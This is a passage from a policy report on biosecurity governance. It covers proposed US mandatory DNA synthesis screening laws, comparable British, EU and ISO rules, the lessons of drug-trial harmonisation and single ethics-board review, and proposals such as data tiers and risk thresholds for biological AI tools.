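A grant condition binds only buyers who have a grant, so to cover the others, Congress would have to regulate the seller. In January 2026, U.S. Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced the *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* to do this. It would apply to anyone who makes and sells synthetic DNA or RNA to people in the United States, and to makers and resellers of synthesis machines.

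The Commerce Department would have a year to write binding rules on screening sequences and customers. It would check compliance through audits and unannounced tests, and suppliers that failed would have a grace period to correct the problem. The government could sue individuals who broke the rules for up to $500,000 and companies for up to $750,000. Commerce would have to review the rules at least every two years.

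The bill would limit the burden on ordinary science. Suppliers could offer a faster review to universities and other institutions with a good record, and the rules would exempt clearly harmless sequences from customer checks. A student ordering a harmless gene for a class experiment would face less scrutiny than someone ordering part of a dangerous virus. On CEPI's form, by contrast, every applicant with an AI tool answers the same questions.

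Congress has made the most progress on a weaker bill, the *Nucleic Acid Standards for Biosecurity Act* (2026), which supports research and technical standards for screening but places no duty on suppliers. The House passed it and sent it to the Senate in July, according to BillTrack50. The Senate bill that would require screening went to the commerce committee after its introduction. A House bill that would also require screening, H.R. 10197, went to the Energy and Commerce Committee on August 31, according to PolicySoup's *H.R. 10197 (119th) Congressional Activities* (2026).

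NTI wants the sponsors to merge the two bills that would make screening mandatory and pass the result early in the next Congress, which begins in January 2027. Any bill not enacted by then will have to be reintroduced. A statute would last longer than the November policy, which a future administration could rewrite, as happened to the 2024 framework.

### The executives' letter

On June 3, 2026, scientists, security experts and business leaders published an open letter asking Congress to make screening mandatory. The Foundation for American Innovation's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) lists the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI among the signatories. Meta's chief AI officer also signed, according to Quartz (2026).

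The signatories argued that a lack of knowledge has kept most people from obtaining biological weapons, and that AI may weaken this barrier. They called the evidence on present dangers "genuinely mixed" and said the case for screening did not depend on any view of AI. The full text, in GEN's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026), also asks suppliers to keep records of orders so that investigators can trace a threat to its source. It suggests that states consider their own requirements and base them on existing federal and industry guidelines to avoid conflicting laws.

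The AI executives were asking for rules on a different industry. Mandatory screening would cost their companies little and reduce the harm someone could do with their models, so their support does not show that they would accept similar rules on releasing a model. The signatures of DNA suppliers are stronger evidence, because those companies would have to pay for the screening. In *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, Jason Gammack, who runs the DNA manufacturer Ansa Biotechnologies, also argues that participation should be compulsory.

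### What Britain, the EU and ISO ask suppliers to check

Britain published voluntary screening guidance in October 2024. It covers sequences, customers, benchtop machines and what to do about a suspicious order. The European Commission proposed binding rules in December 2025 as part of a Biotech Act. Every business that makes or sells synthetic DNA or RNA in the EU would have to screen, and benchtop machines would need built-in screening. Mehta and Hopkins expect the EU to adopt the act in 2027.

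The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published ISO 20688-2 in March 2024. In *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening*, Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues (2026) call it the first globally negotiated standard for screening DNA orders. It has no legal force unless a government or customer requires it.

| | Who should screen | What they check | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
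| US policy, 2026 | Suppliers to holders of federal life sciences funding | Customers, and orders of 50 or more nucleotides | Buyers can lose federal funding |
| British guidance, 2024 | All suppliers | Customers and sequences of concern | None |
| EU proposal, 2025 | All who make or sell in the EU | Orders, with a duty to report suspicious transactions | Fines of up to 5% of global revenue |
| ISO 20688-2, 2024 | Suppliers that adopt it | Orders for gene fragments, genes and genomes | None |

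The proposed European fines could be much larger than the American ones. For a supplier with $300 million in annual revenue, the EU maximum would be $15 million, 20 times the limit for a company in the Senate bill. However, national authorities would enforce the EU rules, so suppliers in different member states might face different degrees of scrutiny.

The rules also differ on which sequences count as worrying. Zakaria and colleagues describe three stages. Early American guidance covered sequences found only in regulated agents, the pathogens and toxins on official control lists. The British guidance concentrates on those agents' genes that are known to contribute to disease or toxicity. More recent American texts extend the check to genes with similar effects from unlisted organisms. A harmless gene unique to a regulated bacterium could therefore prompt questions under the early American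 guidance but not under the British guidance.

The Sequence Biosecurity Risk Consortium, an industry and research group, is developing a standard definition. Until governments adopt one, a supplier that screens orders in several countries can use the strictest definition everywhere it sells, much as OpenAI wrote one framework for both California and the EU.

### Why screening is easier to align than a risk-benefit judgement

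Screening at DNA suppliers involves relatively few organisations. A map by IBBIS, an international biosecurity organisation in Geneva, lists just over 700 suppliers worldwide. Each serves many laboratories, so a change at one large company affects thousands of projects without requiring every researcher, university and funder to adopt a new procedure. China has no national screening rules, but its large suppliers BGI and Tsingke have joined the industry consortium and say they follow its standards.

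Screening is also easier to test. NIST can give every screener the same set of sequences and count how many hazardous ones each recognises and how many harmless ones each flags by mistake. Nobody has a comparable set of correct answers for checking the ratings on CEPI's form.

Suppliers also avoid the hardest part of a risk-benefit review, which is deciding whether a project is worthwhile. A vaccine laboratory and a basic research group can both buy a sequence of concern if they have a legitimate use for it. This avoids disputes over the value of scientific knowledge, but it also limits what screening can replace. UKRI might refuse to fund a project because safer research would give the same result, and a supplier could still properly fill the order if someone else paid for the work.

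Finally, many suppliers want equal rules. Companies that screen orders bear a cost that their competitors can avoid, as the preamble to the November policy acknowledges. Suppliers such as Twist and Ginkgo have endorsed screening bills. Applicants for research grants have less to gain from a common review, since a stricter review of other people's projects does not make their own work cheaper. AI developers are more like the DNA suppliers. A developer that delays a model for safety reasons can lose customers to a rival, so it could also benefit from a rule that binds both.

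### Objections and replies

The most common objection to screening is its cost, since it takes staff time and can delay orders. Large suppliers can spread that cost over more orders, so Mehta and Hopkins warn that regulation could entrench them at the expense of smaller firms. Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at MIT who supports the November policy, expects it to give university biosafety officers much more work.

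They propose developing a market in screening services, so that a small supplier can hire a screener instead of building its own system. Public NIST standards would help suppliers compare these services. The Senate bill would also give suppliers technical assistance, including help with ambiguous results. These measures reduce small suppliers' disadvantage but do not remove it, because they still have to check customers and keep records for years.

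Zakaria and colleagues cite studies for Britain and the EU that found a favourable economic case for screening. Zakaria led the EU study, so it is not independent support. Any such calculation depends on how much screening lowers the chance of a pandemic, which nobody can measure well. If screening cost $50 million a year and a pandemic would cost $1 trillion, screening would pay for itself by reducing the yearly chance of a pandemic by one in 20,000. The small size of that reduction helps the case for screening.

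Screening coverage is also very uneven, and the industry is far from a common minimum. Only 69 of the roughly 700 known suppliers have screening that outsiders can identify. Sentinel Bio wants more than 80%, or over 560 companies, to screen both orders and customers by 2030. The current count may understate how much of the DNA sold is screened, because the larger companies commonly screen and some others may do so without disclosing it.

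Critics also worry that if only some suppliers screen, customers with something to hide will have a reason to choose those that do not. Stricter rules in one country could then move business abroad without reducing the danger, while the companies that comply lose sales. This is the unilateralist's curse again, because the least careful supplier determines the level of protection.

Mehta and Hopkins reply that access to the American market gives foreign suppliers a reason to screen. They also suggest that countries could agree in trade deals to recognize each other's screening certificates, so that a supplier would not need a separate assessment for each country. Mutual recognition is safer for screening than for ethics reviews, because governments could give every certified screener the same test. But market access does not influence a supplier that sells nothing to the United States or Europe.

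For those suppliers, Zakaria and colleagues recommend starting with basic checks and strengthening them over time. They warn that if rich countries make their most advanced methods the entry requirement, suppliers elsewhere may not take part. They found that many companies in poorer countries do not screen because their governments have never asked them to, and that few oppose screening. IBBIS offers a screening tool developed with experts from four continents, and hosts it in Switzerland so that it does not appear to belong to any one government.

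Gigi Gronvall, the Johns Hopkins biosecurity expert who criticised the July policy, considers screening necessary but only one tool among many. She would put more money into vaccines, hospital preparedness and other defences that would help in any pandemic, whether natural or caused by misuse.

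## How medicine aligned its reviews

Drug regulators and hospital ethics boards must weigh benefit against risk, whereas a DNA supplier can follow a common standard without deciding whether a customer's project is worthwhile. Medicine has two long-running efforts to align the work of these regulators and boards. Since 1990 an international council has written common rules for drug trials, although each country still decides which drugs to allow. Within the United States, most federally funded studies that run at several sites must now rely on a single ethics board.

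### Five steps to a common guideline

In 1990, the regulators and drug industries of the United States, Europe and Japan founded what is now the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), which writes technical guidelines on how companies make and test medicines. ICH's *Guideline for Good Clinical Practice E6(R3)* (2026), which covers trials in people, is meant to help regulators accept trial data from one another's territory. A company can then run a trial in Japan and submit the results in Europe. This is narrower than mutual recognition, because the European regulator accepts the Japanese data without accepting the Japanese regulator's decision.

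A guideline begins as a concept paper, and ICH's management committee must endorse the project. The experts who will write the guideline then appoint a leader, who may come from a regulator or from industry, according to EUPATI's *International Council on Harmonisation (ICH)*, a training page for patients. Five steps follow:

1. The expert group agrees on a technical draft.
2. ICH's assembly confirms that there is enough scientific consensus, and the regulators adopt the draft for consultation.
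3. Each regulator collects comments under its own procedures, and the experts revise the text.
4. The regulators in the assembly adopt the final guideline.
5. Each regulator puts it into effect through its own laws or guidance.

ICH released a public draft of its first guideline on good clinical practice in April 1995 and adopted the guideline in May 1996. It made no substantial change to it until November 2016. The third revision went out for consultation in May 2023, and European regulators took comments until that September, according to the European Medicines Agency's *ICH E6(R3) Guideline for Good Clinical Practice* (2026). ICH adopted the revision in January 2025. On June 3, 2026, it adopted an annex on newer kinds of trial, such as those that collect data outside a clinic or use ordinary medical records.

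The third revision took effect in the EU 26 months after its public draft. At that pace, an AI standard drafted in December 2026 would take effect in early 2029. Anthropic issued five versions of its scaling policy between February and July 2026. ICH partly makes up for its slowness by keeping the principles general and putting the detail in annexes. Companies may depart from an annex if they can justify their approach and still achieve the annex's purpose.

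### What each regulator still decides

Under the guideline, whoever runs a trial must get an independent ethics board's approval, obtain the participants' informed consent and keep records that inspectors can check. A trial may start and continue "only if the anticipated benefits justify the known and anticipated risks". Benefits to society count, but the participants' safety takes priority over the interests of science and society. ICH sets no numerical threshold for weighing benefits against risks, and the guideline does not set out when a regulator should approve a drug.

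Suppose a trial finds that a new blood thinner prevents 12 strokes and causes 10 serious bleeds for every 1,000 patients. Two regulators can accept both figures, yet one may approve the drug and the other refuse it because it gives more weight to the bleeding. The guideline makes it more likely that both regulators are working from the same reliable facts when they disagree. Governments can also agree to the guideline more easily because they keep control over their own markets.

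### Savings, delays and who sets the terms

Accepting the same trial could greatly reduce the number of people needed for drug testing. If three regulators each required a separate trial of 3,000 people, a company would have to enrol 9,000. If all three accept one trial, 6,000 fewer people take part, and a drug that seriously harms 1% of those who take it harms up to 60 fewer people. EMA's *ICH E6 Good clinical practice* describes a framework that supports global drug development but does not estimate how much time it saves. This would be difficult to estimate because the largest markets all adopted the guideline, leaving few comparable countries without it.

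Even ICH's members, who must implement its guidelines, adopt them at different times. The third revision took effect in the EU in July 2025 and in Switzerland that August. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) published it in September, according to The CRC Toolkit, a website for research staff. Britain wrote the principles into its trial regulations, which took full effect in April 2026, according to the British government's *Clinical trials for medicines*. For nine months, a company running one trial in France and Britain had to work with two versions of the rules. The 2026 annex will apply in the EU from January 15, 2027.

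ICH's origins invite the criticism that industry and rich countries set the terms. Company experts help write the draft before the public sees it. ISPE, an engineering society for the drug industry, says that even in the consultation, people outside ICH's regions usually comment through an industry association. An older article from RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals, called ICH "something of an opaque organization" because it did not release minutes or transcripts of its meetings, but also reported plans to publish agendas and work plans.

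ICH's defenders can reply that companies know how trials work in practice and that only regulators adopt the final text. European regulators also consulted patients and clinicians in 2020, before the third revision was drafted. But a company that helps write the first draft still has more influence than a patient group that comments on it three years later.

Countries that had no part in writing a guideline may adopt it because their companies want to export or their regulators lack the staff to write their own. In 2026 the Egyptian Drug Authority (2026) formally adopted ICH's guidelines on drug quality, describing them as globally recognised. This spreads the standard with little extra work, but a rule designed for a large American company may be expensive for a small manufacturer elsewhere. Zakaria and colleagues raised the same concern about DNA screening.

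### One ethics board for many hospitals

The second effort concerns institutional review boards (IRBs), which approve research on people but do not cover most AI research. When a trial ran at 30 American hospitals, 30 boards could review the same plan and ask for different changes. Since January 2018, NIH has required a single board for most multisite studies it funds. The Common Rule, which covers research funded by many federal agencies, has required one since January 2020. Both requirements started later than planned. *The IRB Reliance Exchange (IREx)* (Serdoz, Edwards and colleagues, 2022) attributes the delays to the size and complexity of the change.

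One board's decision can bind many institutions because each signs a reliance agreement, a contract that hands the ethics review to that board. The board reviews the study plan and a model consent form. Each institution then sends it information about local conditions, such as state law and the usual treatment for the disease. The board approves the institutions one by one, often without a full meeting, and reviews later changes to the study and reports of harm.

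Negotiating a new contract for every study would use up much of the time saved. So in 2016 an NIH-funded project launched SMART IRB, a national agreement that an institution signs once and can use for many studies. More than 1,300 institutions had joined by early 2026, according to *Ten years of Central IRB review for an NIH-funded large clinical trial network* (Linke, Braggs-Brown and colleagues, 2026). An institution with its own review board can join only after a quality assessment, which gives the others some reason to trust its reviews.

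The hospital remains legally responsible for the safety of research on its premises. Only the hospital can discipline its investigators, because the outside board has authority only over the study. This division of responsibilities is the main reason the rule has saved less work than its supporters hoped.

### Faster approval, more paperwork

The National Cancer Institute, part of NIH, created a central review board for its large cancer trials in 2001, and early results were encouraging. The researchers Wagner, Murray and Goldberg surveyed sites that used the central board and sites that used their own. NIH's *Centralized Review Process Markedly Expedites Approval of Cancer Clinical Trials* (2009) reported their finding that trials using the central board started just over a month sooner on average. They also found that it reduced the work of investigators and board staff. But only 60% of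 research staff and 42% of board staff replied, and the sites that joined may have been better organised to begin with.

A comparison within a single trial was less conclusive. *Outcomes of shared institutional review board* (Martin, Allman and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 45 sites in a trial of blood pressure treatment during pregnancy. Approval took a median of 41 days at the seven sites that shared a board and 56 days at the 38 that used their own. The difference was not statistically significant, and with so few sites sharing a board, it could easily be due to chance.

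Later data from Serdoz and colleagues, who run an online system for single-board reviews, show that additional sites spent much longer preparing applications than waiting for approval. The board took a median of 33 days to approve the first site. For additional sites, the median was 12 days from application to approval, but preparing those applications took a median of 108 days in 2020. Hospitals' own research offices typically took 17 days and the lead team 16, so most of the delay probably came from local researchers working out what their own institution required. The delay was getting shorter as people gained experience. *Navigating the challenges of initiating pediatric device trials* describes one trial in which the first institution needed 11 months for approval and later ones averaged one month.

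A shared contract doesn't guarantee speed either. In *Factors Associated with IRB Review Time in a Non-Federally Funded Study*, Lamers-Johnson, Will and colleagues (2023) followed 85 sites and found that approval took longest at those using the SMART IRB agreement. The agreement may not have caused the delay. Sites at major research universities took 103 days longer than others, and those universities may have been more likely to use the agreement.

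The University of Michigan's cancer centre measured staff time as well as speed. *Commercial vs. Internal IRBs* (Sibilsky Enselman, Humfleet and Bashllari) compared 41 industry studies that used outside central boards with 41 that used the university's own. Studies with a central board were ready to start in a median of 164 days, compared with 240 for the others. However, staff recorded 23% more effort per working day during start-up and 30% more afterwards. Because start-up took 79 working days instead of 114, total start-up effort may have fallen by about 15%. The later increase is less likely to have been offset in this way, because nothing suggests that the studies became shorter.

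Much of the extra work comes from hospitals that repeat a review they have handed to another board. *Implementation of single IRB review for multisite human subjects research* (Green, Goodman and colleagues, 2023) reports on a workshop of 63 invited specialists from 47 organisations. Participants said that most hospitals still required an internal submission, and that some of these amounted to a full second review. A hospital does need to check whether it has the nurses and equipment for a study. The specialists also thought that the rule added work for low-risk studies, which a local board can usually approve in under two weeks. These are the opinions of experienced staff, and the workshop did not measure how common the problem is.

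The best evidence that a second review cancels the benefit of central review comes from Europe. *How do 66 European institutional review boards approve one protocol* describes a brain injury study in which central approval took a median of 138 days and purely local approval took 50. The median for central approval was 98 days where the decision applied to the whole country, but 189 where other hospitals had to add an extensive local review. Central review may not have caused all of the delay, because the study compared countries with different systems and the local group had only ten centres.

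Central review also needs its own budget. Universities normally pay for ethics review from the part of a grant that covers overheads. When NIH set up a network for stroke trials, it agreed that a central board would cost more than overheads covered and let the network charge the cost directly. Linke and colleagues describe how the network later reduced the board's workload by returning some tasks to hospitals. In a sample of ten sites, 29 of the 48 changes the board had approved were staff changes, which hospitals now mostly check themselves.

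Opinion on the rule is still divided. In *Responses to Commentaries on “Ethics as if Your Life Depended on It”*, Pearce (2026) disputes another researcher's view that the rule has solved the problem of delay, pointing out that it does not cover company-funded trials regulated by the FDA. Pearce is campaigning to give patients more control over research. The FDA proposed a similar rule in 2022, but sharing a board was still optional in February 2026 under the *Cooperative research* section of its regulations in the Code of Federal Regulations. Studies of approval times are more mixed than either side suggests.

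### Whether people are better protected

None of these studies measured whether a single board protects participants as well as many boards do. Suppose a trial has 20 hospitals and its consent form hides a serious risk that each board has a 10% chance of missing. With separate boards, an average of two hospitals would use the faulty form, and at least one board would almost certainly notice the problem and could warn the others. With a single board, the average is still two, but there is a 10% chance that all 20 hospitals use the faulty form and a 90% chance that none does. The single board therefore needs to be better than the typical board it replaces, or to have someone else check its work.

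Federal inspectors do little checking of the boards that review research in the United States. *Institutional Review Boards* (2023), a report by Congress's audit agency, the GAO, found that the country had about 2,300 boards and that one of the two offices responsible for overseeing them aimed to make only three or four routine inspections a year. Neither office had assessed how well the boards protect people, partly because no validated measure exists. A company that can choose among independent boards, which are not part of a research institution, has some reason to pick a lenient one. The share of investigational drug research reviewed by independent boards rose from 25% in 2012 to 48% in 2021.

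The two efforts therefore aligned different things:

| | ICH guideline | US single-board rule |
|---|---|---|
| Documents and definitions | Common standard for trials | Common contract available, but forms and definitions vary |
| Procedure | Common principles, with national rules | One main review, with local checks |
| Judgement of benefit against risk | Each regulator decides on the drug | One board decides on the ethics of the study |
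| Responsibility for mistakes | Stays with each regulator | Divided between the board and each hospital |

The United States could combine the boards' judgements because the boards already worked under the same federal regulations. Even so, the right judgement can depend on local differences. If hospitals normally treat a disease differently, the same experimental treatment may add little risk at one and a lot at another, and a distant board may not know where the added risk is greater.

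### How far the comparison with AI goes

Drug companies follow ICH's guidelines because they cannot sell a new medicine without a regulator's approval. The European Commission can restrict an AI model's access to the market, but a developer does not need its permission before release. American regulators have no comparable power. Public funders are more like NIH, which required many universities to use a single review board as a condition of its grants. But NIH's rule did not cover privately funded trials, just as most funders' reviews do not cover privately funded AI projects.

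A medicine is also more stable to review than a general-purpose AI model. Its composition is fixed, and a regulator approves it for a particular condition at a particular dose. A developer may update a general-purpose model every few months, and the same model can tutor a child and help design an experiment. A biological AI model with a narrow purpose is more like a drug because reviewers can at least agree on what it is for, but users can still retrain it once its weights are public.

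The biggest difference between medicine and AI is the evidence available to reviewers. If a drug seriously harms 1% of patients, a trial that gives it to 1,000 people will reveal about ten cases. If a model adds a one-in-10,000 chance per year of a catastrophic attack, no trial can detect it, so reviewers have to rely on indirect tests, which GovAI found hard to compare between developers. Medicine's experience suggests that reviewers can align their procedures without a good measure of harm, as the American ethics boards did, but will then struggle to learn whether the change made anyone safer.

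The people at risk also differ. ICH's guideline focuses on trial participants, who know they are taking part and can leave, whereas the victims of a misused model would never have agreed to the risk. A common AI guideline could borrow ICH's five steps and its rules on records and independent review, but it would need to define differently whose risks count.

AI companies also have less to gain from an agreement than drug companies did. A common trial standard can save a drug company from repeating a study of thousands of patients, whereas OpenAI could satisfy California and the EU by writing one document. That could change if governments require expensive tests, such as long laboratory studies with human volunteers, and each insists on its own version.

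The hospitals' experience is the more useful warning for research funders. Hospitals signed contracts to accept another board's decision, then often reviewed the study again because they would still be responsible if something went wrong. Similarly, if a foundation accepted UKRI's review of a risky AI model and the model later caused harm, the foundation's trustees would have to explain why they had funded it. They would therefore probably want their own staff to check the project first.

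## Proposals for a shared international minimum

Under a common minimum, every funder, developer and government would keep its own review, so none would face the hospitals' problem of relying on another body's decision. Several groups have proposed such a minimum, or parts of one, first for biology and more recently for AI in general. By early December 2026, no international agreement had made any of these proposals binding.

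A complete proposal would specify what triggers a review, who performs it, how benefits are weighed, and who enforces the result. Most current proposals specify only some of these.

### A framework that any country can adapt

The broadest proposal is the World Health Organization (WHO)'s *Global guidance framework for the responsible use of the life sciences* (2022), which covers accidents, unexpected findings and deliberate misuse. WHO counts genomics, proteomics and bioinformatics as life sciences, as the 2026 US policy does, so the framework can apply to biological AI models.

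WHO's framework offers checklists for seven groups, including governments, research institutions, funders, publishers and companies, and WHO expects each group to adapt them. Seven scenarios show how the advice might work in practice, including one on mutational scanning, in which scientists test many mutations of a protein to learn what each does. The framework does not set a trigger for a review or create a reviewer, and nobody enforces it because it is guidance.

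WHO wants governments to reduce risks without hampering useful research, but it defines risk assessment as estimating possible harms and choosing controls. It acknowledges in *Questions and answers on governing dual-use research* (2026) that no international standard exists for weighing the risks and benefits of dual-use research. A funder that adopts WHO's framework must therefore still choose how to weigh them, for example by using UKRI's rule that benefits must significantly outweigh risks or CEPI's scale, which has no cut-off.

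The WHO framework's main strength is its broad support. Its expert groups included scientists and officials from Algeria, China, India, Namibia and the United States, so it is harder to dismiss as a standard that rich countries wrote for everyone else. However, the United States left WHO in January 2026, so US agencies now have less reason to follow WHO guidance.

WHO notes that many countries have no system for governing biological risks. Creating one takes money and trained staff that a small institute may need for the research itself. WHO says countries can start from different points and build up gradually. UNB's *WHO launches framework to safely unlock benefits of life sciences* reports that the framework calls for technical and financial support for poorer countries, though this does not oblige richer countries to pay. WHO Africa's *Piloting of the global guidance framework for the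 responsible use* describes a trial of the framework in Uganda.

### Choosing which biological models to evaluate

A binding rule for a much smaller set of projects was the aim of Bloomfield, Pannu and colleagues (2024), in *AI and biosecurity*. They urged governments to require an independent evaluation of advanced biological models before release, regardless of who paid for them. Two kinds of model would qualify:

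1. models trained on very large amounts of biological data with very large computing resources, for example more than 10^26 operations;
2. models trained with less computing on especially sensitive data that is not widely available, such as new data linking a virus's genes to its capacity for pandemic spread.

In the United States, a federal agency would have the power to order the evaluation and impose safety measures. Evaluators would test whether a model could plausibly help make a pathogen more transmissible, more harmful or better at evading immunity. Making the pathogen to check the answer could be dangerous, so they could test related abilities on harmless organisms instead. Officials would set the thresholds in advance and decide on restrictions "with a presumption toward openness". They would need a reason to restrict a model, which gives benefits some weight, but nobody would have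 to show that the benefits exceed the risks.

Developers of biological models had already pledged to evaluate their own work. Bloomfield and colleagues considered the pledge valuable but insufficient, because academics are under pressure to publish quickly and often lack expertise in biosecurity. They supported mandatory DNA synthesis screening but rejected the argument that it makes model reviews unnecessary, because they thought some malicious users would still get past it.

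The triggers proposed by Bloomfield and colleagues would miss some important models. Evo 2, for example, meets neither condition because it was trained on public data with one-fiftieth of the suggested computing power. GovAI's *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools* calls it an open question whether computing power is a good guide to the abilities of biological tools. Bloomfield and colleagues expected the definition to need changes and wanted regulators to have some freedom to make them.

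The Global Risk Index for AI-enabled biological tools selects models by what they can do. RAND, an American research organisation, produced it with the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank. Zakaria (2026) describes the method in *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools*. The researchers defined eight categories, such as protein engineering and vaccine design, and found 1,131 tools. They selected 57 of the most advanced for closer study, assessed each one's maturity, availability and potential for misuse, and combined these assessments into a single score.

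RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* rated 13 of 57 tools "Red", meaning high concern. Another 15 were "Amber", which calls for case-by-case follow-up, and the other 29 needed no immediate action. Eight of the 13 Red tools were open source. The researchers deliberately chose advanced tools, so the 23% of the sample rated Red does not represent biological AI tools in general. If the 1,074 tools outside the sample were all harmless, Red tools would make up about 1% of the total.

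The International AI Safety Report cites a separate survey of 375 biological AI tools, of which only 3% had any safeguards.

The index also suggests that many governments would need to adopt a minimum. In their 2024 article, Bloomfield and colleagues found that 83% of 59 publications on biological models had authors in the United States, Britain, China or Germany. The index's 57 advanced tools have developers in 24 countries, and its full set of 1,131 tools has developers in 76. The two samples differ too much to show a trend, but rules in only those four countries would leave gaps.

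A Red rating does not oblige anyone to act. RAND is building a continuously updated successor, the Risk Index Observatory, with a calculator that developers can use to assess their own tools. RAND plans to publish summaries but reserve detailed assessments for trusted governments. This is prudent because a public ranking of tools by danger could help people looking for a dangerous one. But a foundation deciding on a grant may have to rely on the summary.

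### Controlling the data instead of the model

Review could begin even earlier, when researchers create the data that models learn from. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) proposes Biosecurity Data Levels (BDLs), which sort new pathogen data into five tiers according to what a model could learn from it.

| Level | What a model could learn | Access |
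|---|---|---|
| BDL-0 | Nothing in the tiers below; includes most biological data | Open |
| BDL-1 | General patterns in viruses that infect animals, plants or fungi | Managed access |
| BDL-2 | Traits such as host range, for viruses likely to cause animal pandemics | Users with accredited identities |
| BDL-3 | Traits such as transmissibility, for viruses likely to infect people | Approval of the intended use |
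| BDL-4 | How variants of potential pandemic viruses become more dangerous than known natural strains | Screening in advance and the strictest security |

For example, influenza genome sequences alone would be BDL-1. If a laboratory added measurements showing that certain variants escape immunity better than natural strains, the combined dataset would be BDL-4. At the top two levels, scientists would run their code inside a secure computing system and take away only results that had passed a check. England's OpenSAFELY service already handles health records this way.

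The lead scientist would classify the data before collecting it, and a local or regional committee would review the classification by a guaranteed deadline. A new independent body, the Pathogen Data Board, would write the rules and review the most worrying experiments. Scientists could appeal. The rules would cover private laboratories as well as grant holders, which would require a statute in the United States. Until Congress acted, NIH could introduce a first version for the research it funds.

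Bloomfield and colleagues want to avoid a separate risk-benefit judgement for each project. They criticise ethics boards for asking members to weigh the risks and benefits of studies far outside their expertise. Under their scheme, the Pathogen Data Board would weigh risks and benefits once, when it defined the data tiers. This treats similar cases alike, but a dataset that could lead to a vaccine would face the same restrictions as a less useful one in the same tier. The main exception is data on a pathogen causing a major outbreak, which they would leave unrestricted.

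They also complain that existing policies make scientists judge what an experiment is "reasonably anticipated" to produce, yet their own tiers use the same phrase. They present the tiers as a first draft, which the board would turn into specific lists of virus families, data types and quantities. Such lists would be easier to apply but could miss new combinations, as lists of named pathogens have.

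Some of the evidence that data controls can work comes from Evo 2 and ESM3, which performed worse on tasks involving viruses after their developers excluded viral data. Some of the researchers who proposed BDLs then trained Evo 2 further on viruses that infect people, and it became better at predicting which variants of the COVID-19 virus escape immunity. This result supports the claim that data matters, but BDLs would apply only to new data, so anyone could still repeat such training with sequences that are already public. Some models also use a virus's sequence alone to predict how well it will thrive. If that approach keeps improving, restricting laboratory measurements will achieve less, and Bloomfield and colleagues accept that they would then have to revise the tiers.

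The main objection to BDLs is that biology depends on open data. Proponents reply that the vast majority of data would stay in BDL-0, and that rules drafted in a hurry after an incident would probably be worse. They add that controlling the most sensitive data could make it safer to publish models openly, because users would lack the data needed to restore a dangerous ability. More than 100 researchers endorsed data controls at a conference marking 50 years since the Asilomar meeting, where scientists agreed on early safety rules for genetic engineering.

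Secure computing is also expensive. Bloomfield and colleagues want Congress to pay for a shared platform that small laboratories could use, with fees covering some of the running costs. They think the scheme can work in the long run only if every country with significant biology laboratories adopts similar rules, so laboratories in poorer countries would need comparable help.

### Deciding the response in advance

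RAND researchers want public and private decision-makers to plan their responses to biological tools in advance, much as OpenAI does for its own models in its Preparedness Framework. Lee and five RAND colleagues (2026) set out an "if-then" framework in *Risk Thresholds and Policy Responses for AI-Enabled Biological Tools*. It links hazardous capabilities to risk thresholds and each capability to policy responses, some of which prepare for later advances.

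The main argument for this approach is speed. Lee and colleagues find that existing rules cannot respond to a new hazardous capability in near real time. Under a process as slow as the ICH's, several generations of AI models could appear before a new rule took effect.

Suppose governments agreed that anyone hosting a model would have to check its users if the model could identify at least 80% of the mutations that let a harmless test virus escape antibodies. Developers would know the rule before they began training, and officials would not have to start a debate after the model appeared. But if the model scored 76% on one country's test and 84% on another's, only the second country would require checks.

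The most serious objection to thresholds, as this example illustrates, is that nobody has agreed how to measure the capabilities. *A five step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*, published by the OECD's AI policy site, notes that current tests often fail to predict how models perform in real use. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, add that small changes to the wording of a question can significantly change a model's score. There is no consensus even on a threshold for computing power, which is much easier to measure. The treaty proposals they reviewed would start regulating models at anywhere from 10^21 to 10^25 operations, a ten-thousandfold range.

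Experts from rival countries agree that this work is unfinished. The 2026 Singapore Consensus on research priorities (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues) had more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, including staff of American and Chinese AI companies. Its priorities for biological and chemical risks include developing practical thresholds for unacceptable risk and studying how much a model would actually help an attacker.

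A high score can also exaggerate the danger. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) recommends analysing every step needed to cause harm, including access to materials, skills and laboratories, because a model's knowledge of biology is only one part of the process. Scholefield and colleagues cite a similar argument by the researcher Luca Righetti that a model that fails a test for a dangerous ability is probably safe in that respect, but one that passes is not necessarily dangerous.

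Suppose 10 of 1,000 tools are dangerous, and a test flags 90% of the dangerous ones and 10% of the harmless ones. It would flag 108 tools, of which only nine would be dangerous. Banning every flagged tool would do a lot of damage, but examining them all more closely could be worthwhile. If-then rules can work with imperfect tests if the first response takes little effort and is reversible. For stricter responses, Righetti suggests more convincing evidence, such as a randomised trial of whether a model helps non-experts.

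Proponents can also argue for agreeing on thresholds before tools reach them. Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026) quotes another RAND report's lead author as saying in August that "most dangerous thresholds have not yet been crossed". RAND's *Biosecurity governance across uncertain artificial intelligence futures* reports that participants in an expert workshop strongly supported if-then frameworks and called for institutions to develop shared ways of measuring AI's effect on biosecurity. Without shared measures, the thresholds would mean different things in different places.

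### Standards and shared tests for AI in general

International standards for managing AI already exist, but they let each organisation decide how much risk to accept. Under ISO/IEC 42001, which ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) published in December 2023, an organisation sets its own criteria for acceptable risk, assesses its AI systems against them and chooses safeguards. Its managers then approve any remaining risk. Outside auditors can certify that the organisation follows the standard, and ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, sets requirements for those auditors. These requirements partly address the complaint that the White House accord does not define who is qualified to audit.

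ISO/IEC 42005, published in 2025, gives guidance on assessing an AI system's impact. The assessor describes the intended uses and foreseeable misuses, identifies who could be affected, and records both benefits and harms. The standard is closer to a risk-benefit review than ISO/IEC 42001 is, but it does not require the benefits to exceed the harms.

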